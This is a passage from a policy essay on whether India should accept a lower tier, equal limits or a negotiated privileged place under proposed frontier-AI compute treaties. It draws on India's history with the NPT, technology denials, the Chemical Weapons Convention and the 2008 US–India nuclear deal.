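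Singh's next premise is that arriving early should not bring permanent privilege. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Singh treats the extension as the turning point. He argues that India could have lived with an untested nuclear option as long as the world had not formally and permanently accepted some countries' weapons.

Making AI limits temporary would weaken this complaint. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes a cap on training compute for an initial ten years, with a review every five. It sets the cap at 100,000 times what Indian language models were then using, so that in practice it would restrain only a handful of American and Chinese companies. The paper calls this plan an "inverse" of the NPT. Opponents of a lower tier can reply that the NPT had an expiry date too. Its members removed it by majority decision, and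 India, as a non-member, had no vote. A review clause reassures a country in the lower tier only if the limits lapse by default, because otherwise the states that benefit from them can renew them.

Singh also argues that the upper tier gave nothing in return. In 1968 India had called the disarmament clause an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Singh points out that by the time the nuclear powers offered a comprehensive test ban in 1996, they had carried out more than 2,000 tests and no longer needed many more. He overstates the case, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five nuclear powers under the treaty has disarmed, and its review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to *Memo from New York* (2026) by VCDNP,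 a disarmament centre in Vienna.

This premise supports a strong argument against export controls like the Diffusion Framework, which put no limit on American companies' own training, but only a weak one against the MIRI draft, which would bind those companies too.

Singh also objected to the test ban as coercive. It could enter into force only if 44 named countries, including India, joined. He thought this violated the principle that a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that doesn't want to be a party. An Indian lawyer could make the same argument against MIRI's penalties for non-members.

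Singh denied that domestic politics had driven the tests. In the same year, however, the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998) reported that well-informed Indians and Pakistanis blamed domestic politics for their governments' refusal to sign the test ban, even though leaders in both countries privately thought it worth signing. Because unequal treatment is easy to campaign against, an Indian government might struggle to win domestic support for a second-tier place in AI even if it judged the terms good.

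In his article, Singh offers the world a choice between disarmament for all and equal security for all. Yet in the last section, headed "Join the Club", he says that India is now a nuclear-weapon state whether or not others grant it the status. A sceptic could conclude that India objected more to its own rank than to the existence of ranks.

Gupta (2017) extended the argument to AI in *India should get ahead of AI apartheid with fighter tech*, warning that India would face an "AI apartheid" like the earlier ones in nuclear, missile and supercomputer technology.

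### Parity with China

China's place in the treaty made India's position much harder to accept. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. When India refused the treaty, China had not signed it either, and did not join until 1992. China had the top rank without any of the duties, while India, its neighbour, would have had to forgo nuclear weapons. Haksar told Gandhi that the absence of two nuclear powers might not have been decisive if one of them had not been a hostile neighbour. Thirty years later, Singh added that China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme in violation of the treaty and had faced no penalty.

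An AI agreement led by Washington and Beijing would put China above India again. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. It is hard to imagine an Indian prime minister telling Parliament that a Chinese inspector could veto an Indian training run, as the MIRI draft would allow. India is also wary of institutions that China leads alone. In July 2026 it stayed out of the new World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, suggested that this decision might isolate India.

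Those who would refuse a lower tier object to turning a temporary lead into a legal right. They would object even if China is far ahead of India in AI and the agreement only recognised that fact, as the NPT recognised which states already had nuclear weapons.

A better answer is that this time the agreement would bind China. Even in 1968, Indian officials saw the value of restraining China. Husain recorded that the Americans and Soviets had privately told India they needed to keep their nuclear lead over China for as long as China posed a threat. He found this more convincing than India's public line. Sanaa Alvira, whose commentary the VCDNP memo summarises, argues that India still benefits from the treaty it refused, because the treaty puts at least some pressure on China's nuclear expansion.

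India could enjoy that benefit from outside because the NPT was going to pass without it. Husain advised the government not to obstruct the treaty, and India's abstention did the members little harm. An AI treaty would be more fragile, because if a country with India's supply of engineers stayed out, others might decide the limits wouldn't hold. India could then end up next to an unrestricted Chinese AI programme.

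### The supercomputers

Refusing a lower tier is easier to recommend if India can build whatever others withhold. The usual example is the American supercomputer. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation by an official of the government's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), gives the popular version, in which India wanted a machine for weather forecasting, the United States refused, and India built its own.

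In November 1987, the government told Parliament that Washington would not release the Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer but had agreed to sell the smaller X-MP/14. The minister said the smaller model had the same technology and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). India's weather service got a Cray with conditions attached, and the *Times of India* later reported that officials had turned away engineers who wanted to use it for work on a fighter aircraft and missiles.

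India never received a second Cray, intended for the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that US officials argued for two years over how to keep the $10 million machine from helping India design nuclear weapons. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then Cray was using the computer, which had 11-year-old technology, to test spare parts at a Wisconsin factory.

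India had meanwhile set up C-DAC in 1988, with three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine capable of a billion operations per second. That budget was about $20 million at the 1988 exchange rate; Auerbach's figure of $10 million fits the 1993 rate. The PARAM 8000 was ready in July 1991, after about 300 person-years of work. The engineers reached the target by linking as many as 256 small processors that anyone could buy. By 1993, the latest PARAM cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, though far behind the best Crays. Foreign universities bought some. India could also use PARAMs in its nuclear programme without asking anyone's permission, so the Americans had lost both a sale and their say in how India used the machine.

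American supporters of the denial were also satisfied. Gary Milhollin, who ran a nuclear arms control project in Washington, said that making India build its own machine vindicated the policy. He argued that no one should sell a person a rifle just because he can make a pistol.

The PARAM was less impressive in use. According to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, buyers had to write their own programs for it, and the weather service planned to buy a new Cray after trying its forecasts on three Indian machines. A former C-DAC engineer who had worked on the trial said the PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable, although he had since joined Cray's parent company. Once Cray could sell in India again, it found customers. In Kuvelkar's list of the country's ten fastest computers in 2019, the top three were Crays, and C-DAC's machine came seventh with roughly a tenth of the leader's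 speed.

The programme gave India skilled people and a usable substitute within three years, and it probably helped persuade Washington to relax its restrictions. But India still depended on foreign processors. The PARAM 8000 ran on transputers, chips designed by the British company Inmos, and the later C-DAC machine ran on Intel's.

### The rocket engines

The second case, the cryogenic rocket engine, took much longer. This type of engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed one to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit. In the late 1980s, ISRO estimated that developing the engine from scratch would take 15 years and importing the technology would take six. In January 1991 it signed a 2.35-billion-rupee contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two finished engine stages and the knowledge to make more.

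Washington objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries that neither India nor the Soviet Union had joined. The State Department said in a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists that US law required sanctions on such deals, and in May 1992 it imposed them on both agencies for two years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* reported that a former Indian foreign secretary had asked what right the Americans had to decide who could have missiles. The military worry was also open to doubt, because an engine that takes days to fuel makes a poor weapon, but US officials were more concerned that India would learn how to assemble the stages of a long-range rocket.

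Russia dropped the technology transfer in 1993 in exchange for a $400 million American space contract and the right to launch foreign satellites. India still got seven finished stages, but not the knowledge to make them. ISRO's chairman promised an Indian version by 1997. According to Frontline's *Russian route* (2014), the first Indian engine caught fire on the test stand in 2000, and the first to fly failed in April 2010. The first successful flight was on 5 January 2014. The Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014) records that the government told Parliament India was the sixth nation to master the technology.

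ISRO put the cost of developing the engine at 3.36 billion rupees, or $54 million, according to SpaceNews. That is cheap for a rocket engine, but the delay also cost money, because India was still paying for European rockets to launch its larger satellites.

Washington was only partly to blame for the delay. ISRO had closed an early cryogenic project in the 1970s and turned down a French offer of the technology for 10 million rupees, a thousandth of what France asked a decade later, according to a companion article in Frontline. The Week (2026) reports that ISRO also abandoned its own engine design after signing the Soviet contract, although an ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had foreseen the sanctions. When the deal collapsed, ISRO chose to copy the Russian engine, using Russian materials and a German-built hydrogen plant. The copy took about 20 years, five more than ISRO had once estimated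 for developing an engine from scratch.

ISRO later built a larger engine of its own design, which first flew in 2017. The Wire's *Why ISRO’s New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* calls the denial a blessing in disguise, but adds that India's Moon and Mars missions depended on American help.

### Imported chips

In both successes, India had a fixed standard to match. The Russian engine dated from the Soviet Moon programme of the 1960s, and a copy was still useful in 2014. A frontier AI model falls behind within months, so an Indian equivalent that arrived three years later, as quickly as the PARAM did, would not be at the frontier.

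The method behind the PARAM may also no longer work. C-DAC made up for the lack of powerful processors by linking many weak ones, which it could freely import. AI companies already link thousands of the most powerful chips, so linking weak ones would do less to close the gap. Under the MIRI draft, a non-member couldn't freely import even weak processors.

India was in a stronger position when it refused the NPT than it is in AI. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, but India had its own uranium and its own plant for separating plutonium. It has no domestic source of competitive AI chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, uses India as one of her two main examples. She considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations, but she doesn't think this forces them to depend on the United States or China.

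Advocates of refusal can reply that accepting a lower rank wouldn't solve the problem, since membership of Pax Silica did not protect India from the shutdown of June 2026. If good standing doesn't guarantee supply, the danger is dependence on imports itself, and India has reason to start reducing it now, even if that takes 20 years. This is a good argument for investing in chips and models but a weaker one for rejecting a treaty in the meantime, since India would still rely on imports during those years.

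### The price of staying out

India's refusal to accept a lower tier in the nuclear order hurt it for several decades. After the 1974 test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. A 1978 US law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India remained largely shut out of nuclear trade until it won an exception in 2008. By then its reactors were running at about half their capacity because it couldn't get enough uranium, and they produced only around 3 percent of the country's electricity.

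The sanctions after the 1998 tests were broader but much shorter. The United States stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit, opposed World Bank loans to India, and restricted exports to some 200 Indian organisations. Japan suspended new lending. India's economy still grew by about 6 percent that year. The United States began to waive its sanctions within months and lifted most of them in 2001, although some of ISRO's centres stayed on the export blacklist for a few more years.

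Those who favor refusal think this record shows that a country of India's size can wait for better terms. India never signed the NPT, kept its weapons, and eventually regained access to nuclear trade. The Stimson Center (2018) notes that the only other countries outside the treaty today are Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. None of them has won comparable terms.

Whether India could wait as long over AI is much less certain. Nuclear power was a small part of its economy, and coal could replace the lost electricity. AI matters directly to India's software exporters, who compete with foreign firms that would keep their access to the best models. The exporters' customers could leave within a year or two, long before an Indian chip industry was ready to help.

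## The case for equal limits on every state

India could object to a lower tier and still accept limits on frontier AI. On this view, it should accept them as long as they bind every state equally, and should lead the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) in proposing them. Under equal limits, India's software exporters would keep their access to foreign models, and the government could sign an agreement without contradicting its public complaint that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was discriminatory.

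### Waslekar's agreement

Sundeep Waslekar, who runs the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, gave the fullest version of this case in a mid-2025 essay for Founding Fuel, where he set out an "AI of Humanity Agreement." It is an analyst's proposal, not government policy, and no endorsement by an Indian minister has come to light. Waslekar complains that Indian policymakers have mostly avoided the question of AI that surpasses human intelligence.

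His agreement would cap training at 10²⁸ FLOP and inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs, at 10²¹ FLOP. Auditors would check both. Governments would also set up a neutral laboratory, the Global AI Accelerator, for research on science, health and climate. India, Brazil and South Africa would host regional centres to train people from across the Global South. To secure the agreement, India would form a core group with Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the group would then approach Washington and Beijing.

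Waslekar argues that frontier AI will affect India's markets and security whether or not India has a say in it, and that the United States and China are already discussing rules. He also thinks India would give up very little, because it will run short of money, electricity, chips and skilled people long before it reaches 10²⁸ FLOP.

The essay caps inference at 10²¹ FLOP but doesn't specify what the cap applies to. A cap on each answer would restrain nobody, because a model like India's largest could write about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before reaching it. A cap per second on a company's whole service would equal about a million H100s at full speed, so it would affect only the largest companies. A lifetime cap would close every AI service in India, since one H100 would reach it in twelve days. Waslekar presumably means something like the per-second cap, but an Indian delegation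 would have to settle this before showing the text to anyone.

His model for the laboratory is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. India is a full member of ITER and supplies about 9 percent of its construction, which is a good precedent for India's standing in the laboratory. But ITER has been very slow. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, hoping to start the reactor in 2016, and now expect research to begin in 2034. The essay also leaves open whether the laboratory could train models above the cap. If it could, the states that ran it would form a new upper tier.

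### How much compute India's largest model took

Waslekar says his cap is 100,000 times what Indian language models were using, which implies about 10²³ FLOP each. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, has since trained a bigger model from scratch in India, with 105 billion parameters (weights), using compute from the IndiaAI Mission.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Sarvam-105B has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the sum should include only those. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* puts the active parameters at 10.3 billion, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives 12 trillion tokens of training data. The estimate is therefore:

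6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could do this in about three weeks. Counting all 105 billion parameters would give a figure ten times too high. But the estimate leaves out later stages that could add a good deal to it, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers.

Sarvam-105B is the largest Indian model with public figures for both size and training data, though a larger model may exist without such figures. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) gives no parameter count for Chariot-1, a family of models launched that November. Chariot-1 is probably no larger than Sarvam-105B, because its developers designed it to run on smartphones and laptops as well as in data centres.

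The leaders' training runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be about 1,350 times the Indian run.

### Which caps would bind India

Most treaty proposals set much lower limits than Waslekar does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10²³, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The table compares these limits and those in the MIRI draft with the Indian and American training runs.

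| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | Effect above it | Sarvam-105B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation | 740 times over | 1,000,000 times over |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Permit and monitoring | 74 times over | 100,000 times over |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only | 7 times over | 10,000 times over |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban | About a quarter under | 1,000 times over |
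| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation | A 14th of the limit | 100 times over |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | A 34th of the limit | 40 times over |
| Waslekar | 10²⁸ | Ban | A 13,500th of the limit | A tenth of the limit |

The MIRI draft would affect India almost immediately. Sarvam would have needed a permit for the original training run, and the draft's separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would limit each later round of improvement to about a seventh of the compute used in that run. The company already released an upgraded version in November 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

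The ban itself would probably stop Sarvam's next big model. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* (July 2026) that the company was building a model with more than a trillion parameters, due within six months. If a tenth of the parameters were active and the training data stayed at 12 trillion tokens, the run would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times MIRI's ceiling. To stay under the ceiling with the same data, Sarvam could activate only 14 billion parameters at a time, or 1.4 percent of the total, which would be an unusually small share.

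Waslekar's cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would not constrain anyone yet. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and would need about 14 months to reach the cap. The 50,000 H100s that India could have bought under the Diffusion Framework's country limit would need 16 years. But frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, the leaders would reach the cap in early 2028. If Indian training runs grew as fast from the end of 2026, India would reach it in late 2032, still within the initial ten-year term. An equal limit could therefore block India's next model or have no effect on India for years, and the government should know which before it endorses the principle.

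### Mustard gas and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best evidence of whether India would let foreign inspectors in if every state had the same duties. The convention has no upper tier, so every member must declare its chemical weapons, destroy all of them by the same deadline and open its civilian chemical industry to inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly had tiers. The United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. President George H. W. Bush dropped this demand in May 1991, and India signed the finished treaty in January 1993, on the second day it was open for signature.

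In June 1997, India declared about 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard (mustard gas). This was embarrassing because India and Pakistan had repeated in a joint declaration in 1992 that they had no chemical weapons. Inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's organisation in The Hague, checked the stocks and the sites where India had made and kept them, then monitored the destruction. India missed the original deadline of April 2007, got a two-year extension, and finished in March 2009, weeks before it ran out. Only Albania and South Korea finished earlier. Russia took until 2017 and the United States until 2023, 11 years after the last date the treaty allowed.

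Inspectors still visit Indian chemical plants. Parliament passed a law in 2000 that makes companies report to the government and let the inspectors in. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection at any site in another country, and the treaty's 41-member council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever asked for one, so India has not faced the treaty's most intrusive kind of inspection.

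India revealed a secret chemical weapons programme and let foreign inspectors watch it end, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set the same rules for every member. This is much better evidence of India's willingness to accept equal limits than a speech about equality. But mustard gas was an old weapon of doubtful military use, and India kept its nuclear option, testing nuclear weapons less than a year after it declared its chemical ones. Giving up an AI technology that Indian companies hope to sell would be harder.

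The OPCW's inspectors also answer to an organisation in which no state has a veto. Seats on its council rotate, with some reserved in practice for countries with large chemical industries, such as India. A government can reject individual inspectors in advance, so India never has to admit a Chinese one. An AI treaty that copied the convention's duties but used the MIRI draft's two-member council would lose most of the features that made inspection acceptable.

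Equal rules have not bound the strongest members equally either. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress attached the same clause to an AI treaty, other members could do little about it.

### The 1988 plan

India has tried to lead a campaign for equal limits before. In June 1988, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the UN General Assembly with a three-stage plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010. In the first stage, which would last until 1994, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would stop producing weapons and the material for them. Governments would also negotiate a replacement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before its original term ended in 1995. The new treaty would commit the nuclear powers to disarm by 2010 and all other countries,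 including India, never to acquire nuclear weapons.

In 1988, unlike in 1968, India offered to give up its nuclear option if the nuclear powers accepted a binding timetable and made visible progress at each stage. Waslekar's agreement has no such sequence. An AI plan on the 1988 model might have the leading companies stop increasing their largest training runs before it asked countries like India to register their clusters and admit inspectors.

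The plan also built on India's work with Argentina, Greece, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, which had joined it in pressing the superpowers on disarmament since 1984. In 1986 the six governments offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests, a practical service that neutral countries could provide in addition to making demands. The equivalent for AI would be neutral inspectors and laboratories that both the United States and China could trust.

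None of the nuclear powers took up Gandhi's plan. The General Assembly's special session ended without an agreed document, and governments never negotiated the replacement treaty. By most accounts, within a year of his speech Gandhi had told Indian scientists to build a usable weapon. His offer may well have been sincere, and he may have ordered the weapon as a hedge because others ignored it. But foreign diplomats who remember this history, or Husain's 1968 note about "purely tactical" arguments, could suspect that India proposes equal limits when it expects others to reject them.

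### Equal rules, unequal positions

India itself has argued against formal equality. Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans testing by all its members, but India refused to sign it, partly because it would have left existing arsenals in place.

A cap on training resembles the test ban more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it stops new models but leaves existing ones running. Under MIRI's ceiling, the roughly 1,350-fold gap between the largest American and Indian training runs would barely change. Waslekar's higher cap would largely avoid this problem, since the leaders would have to stop while India kept going. But India would catch up only in training, and the leading companies would still have more chips to serve customers and probably better data.

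Better algorithms are a more serious problem for him. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at 10²⁸ FLOP ten years from now would achieve what would take almost 60,000 times as much computation today. His agreement provides for a review only every five years, and the factor would reach 243 in that time. Miotti and Wasil want a review at least annually, and other researchers in the survey by Scholefield and colleagues suggest one every couple of months.

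If the members cut the cap to a third of its level each year to keep pace with better algorithms, the leaders would reach it in about ten months, and India in three and a half years, at around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This might suit India, because it would draw level sooner and a run of that size would by then match one of 10²⁸ today. But this works only if Indian developers have the better algorithms too. Companies keep many of theirs secret, so the one with the best methods would get the most out of the same allowance. MIRI would ban research into such algorithms, which would bring back inspectors and intrude much more on Indian universities.

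A training cap can also miss the models that matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training, where extra compute brought better returns. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages. A reply pointed out that the very largest could have used more. Still, most of these models used at most a hundredth of what Waslekar would allow, so his cap as written would not have slowed them.

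Waslekar could lower the cap, but that would give the United States and China more reason to refuse. They would give up little by accepting a cap of 10²⁸ because they are still below it, while a cap of 10²⁴ would end their frontier programmes. Waslekar thinks both governments are more open to limits than people assume, since neither wants a few corporations to hold so much power. That is plausible, but the Chemical Weapons Convention became possible only after the superpowers had decided they could do without chemical weapons, and neither the United States nor China has decided that about frontier AI.

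India would also have to hold its coalition together. It already signs joint texts on AI with Brazil and South Africa through the BRICS group, but the other proposed partners have more to lose. South Korea was in the top group of the Diffusion Framework. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, had trained a model using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, compiled mostly by mid-2025, includes none from India. A cap low enough to restrain the Americans would therefore stop the Saudis before it stopped India's current model, and the Saudis might prefer their own deal with Washington.

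## The case for bargaining for a privileged place

India could also seek its own deal with Washington. Supporters accept that some countries will rank above others in AI and think India should trade its cooperation for a better place than the rules would give it. Their model is the US–India nuclear deal of 2005–2008, which gave India most of the civilian benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without requiring it to sign the treaty or give up its weapons.

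### The bargain of 2005 and 2006

In July 2005, President George W. Bush told Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would ask Congress to change US law and other supplier countries to change their rules so that India could buy nuclear fuel and reactors. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls, and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from countries that lacked it. Bush and Singh (2005) declared in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* that India would acquire "the same benefits and advantages" as other leading nuclear countries.

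According to the Arms Control Association, Singh assured Parliament eleven days later that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme. Tellis (2005) wrote in *A Bold Step Forward* that the deal would end what Jaswant Singh had called "nuclear apartheid" if both sides carried it out.

The two governments agreed on a separation plan in March 2006. India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the new concession was eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. The share of capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent.

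India drew up the list itself, and the Government of India's *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006) calls the choice "solely an Indian determination". India left out the other eight reactors and its breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. It also excluded any facility inside a larger strategic site, even one that did no strategic work. The excluded reactors could go on supplying the public grid, and India would decide whether any future reactor was civilian. Several of its other promises required little new action because India was already keeping them. The plan lists the test moratorium and the new export controls as commitments India had fulfilled.

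India worried most about fuel and got four assurances from the United States, which would write fuel supply into the bilateral agreement, help India negotiate a supply agreement with the IAEA, and support a strategic fuel reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India accepted safeguards in perpetuity but reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. It never defined these measures, which the head of its Atomic Energy Commission called "unspecified sovereign actions".

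### Congress, the inspectors and the suppliers

The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, let the president exempt India from the 1978 ban on nuclear exports once he certified that seven conditions were met. These included a credible separation plan, a safeguards agreement and a consensus decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two governments settled the text of their bilateral agreement in July 2007.

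The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. Under this umbrella agreement, India adds facilities to a list, and inspectors cover whatever is on it. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a June 2012 Congressional Research Service report, points out that India has no duty to add new facilities or even to follow its separation plan. But a facility can receive foreign supplies only if it is under safeguards, so India has a reason to list it. India also signed an Additional Protocol, which normally gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared work, but India's version requires only information about nuclear exports.

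The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 member governments and decided by consensus, needed two special meetings to agree on a waiver for India. Some members wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and to end all trade if India tested another weapon. The waiver of 6 September 2008 includes neither condition. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members supply India's safeguarded civilian facilities on the basis of several Indian commitments, including the "unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". Two days before the waiver, a spokesman for India's ruling Congress party had said India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its national interest required.

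The peace organisation WILPF condemned the "strong-arm pressure" Washington had put on six governments opposed to the deal. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Manmohan Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The US Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and it took effect on 6 December 2008.

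### What India kept, and what it never received

India kept its weapons and its legal freedom to test, and it kept inspectors out of a large part of its nuclear programme. The breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India refused in 2006 to put under safeguards, started its first chain reaction in April 2026. The United States also agreed in principle to let India reprocess spent fuel, but only in new plants dedicated to safeguarded material.

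India is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has never had a vote in it. India promised to follow the group's guidelines, including later changes to them, and in exchange the group's chair consults it. The United States announced in 2010 that it would support full membership for India. The group discussed the question in 2011 and 2012 without deciding, and China has since led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

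The exception also shrank after India won it. In June 2011, less than three years after the waiver, the suppliers agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to members of the treaty, which ruled out India. The fuel assurances had already weakened. The American law that approved the deal limited India's fuel reserve to "reasonable reactor operating requirements". The law also made it US policy to try to stop other countries from replacing American supplies if Washington ever suspended them, whereas the assurances of 2006 would have led Indians to expect help finding other suppliers. Congress apparently wanted to prevent India from stockpiling fuel and then testing a nuclear weapon.

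India had already seen a written guarantee of access from one US government fail when the law changed under another. In 1963, the United States gave an unusual guarantee of fuel for the two reactors it was to build at Tarapur, near Mumbai. It stopped supplying the fuel after its 1978 export law, and India had to turn to France and later to others.

### The price at home

Singh's government depended on Communist and other left-wing parties, which opposed the deal. In November 2007 they let the government open talks with the IAEA on the understanding that it would bring the draft back to a joint committee, but it never showed the committee the text. When the government went to the IAEA's board in July 2008, four left-wing parties withdrew their support, and Singh survived a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 votes to 256. India's constitution did not require him to consult Parliament on the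 agreement, but he nearly lost office over it. His coalition won the 2009 election more comfortably.

The liability law did more lasting damage. Most countries make a nuclear plant's operator alone pay for an accident, so that companies selling equipment don't face unlimited claims. India's Parliament, mindful of the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster and the small sums its victims received from an American company, gave operators a right to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. The Diplomat's *The India US Nuclear Deal Untying the Gordian Knot of Nuclear Liability* (2025) describes how this 2010 law went beyond the international convention India had agreed to join as part of the deal. American companies stayed away, and an insurance pool that Washington and New Delhi tried in 2015 failed to reassure them.

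Parliament removed suppliers' automatic liability only in December 2025, with the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover money from a supplier if their contract expressly allows it, or from someone who meant to cause the damage, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had promised in opposition to renegotiate the nuclear deal, passed the act in government, while Congress, which had made the deal, accused the BJP of giving in to Washington, as National Herald's *Congress links SHANTI Bill to US nuclear liability push* reports.

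India's AI deal could run into the same trouble. If a foreign model caused serious harm in India, Parliament might make the model's developer liable, and the developer might respond by leaving the market that the government had just bargained to open.

### How much trade followed

The deal solved India's fuel shortage. India imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25, and its annual electricity output from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion to 39.2 billion kilowatt-hours, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. By April 2026, 16 reactors, with almost three-quarters of India's nuclear capacity, were under safeguards, Outlook Business reports.

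The United States gained very little of this business. In 2008, India told Washington that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, but it hasn't built any. France has a plan for up to six reactors but hasn't built any either. Only Russia has gone ahead, at a site where it was already working before the waiver. A written answer to the Parliament of India lists uranium imports since 2020 from companies in Kazakhstan, Canada and Uzbekistan, but none from an American company. In July 2026, American nuclear firms were still "exploring opportunities" in India, according to Pandey's *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official*. A month later, they were preparing comments on the draft rules for the SHANTI Act, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

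This looks like a very good bargain for India, because Washington did the diplomatic work and India bought from whomever it liked. American officials may see it differently and ask for firm orders before they grant the next exception.

### Joining as a rule-maker

India did get full membership of three other export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. China belongs to none of the three, so it could not keep India out. Washington had objected under the missile regime to India's purchase of Russian rocket engines. India now helps decide what such groups withhold from others, and it can block changes it dislikes because they work by consensus.

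This is good evidence that India will join an unequal arrangement if it gets a say in the rules. It also shows patience, because India aligned its export controls with the missile regime's in 2005, eleven years before it could vote there. But these groups coordinate what their members sell. None sends inspectors to Indian laboratories or limits what India may build for itself, so membership is weak evidence that India would accept a treaty that did both.

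### An AI version of the deal

No Indian or American official has published an AI version of the nuclear deal, so the possible parallels below are inferences.

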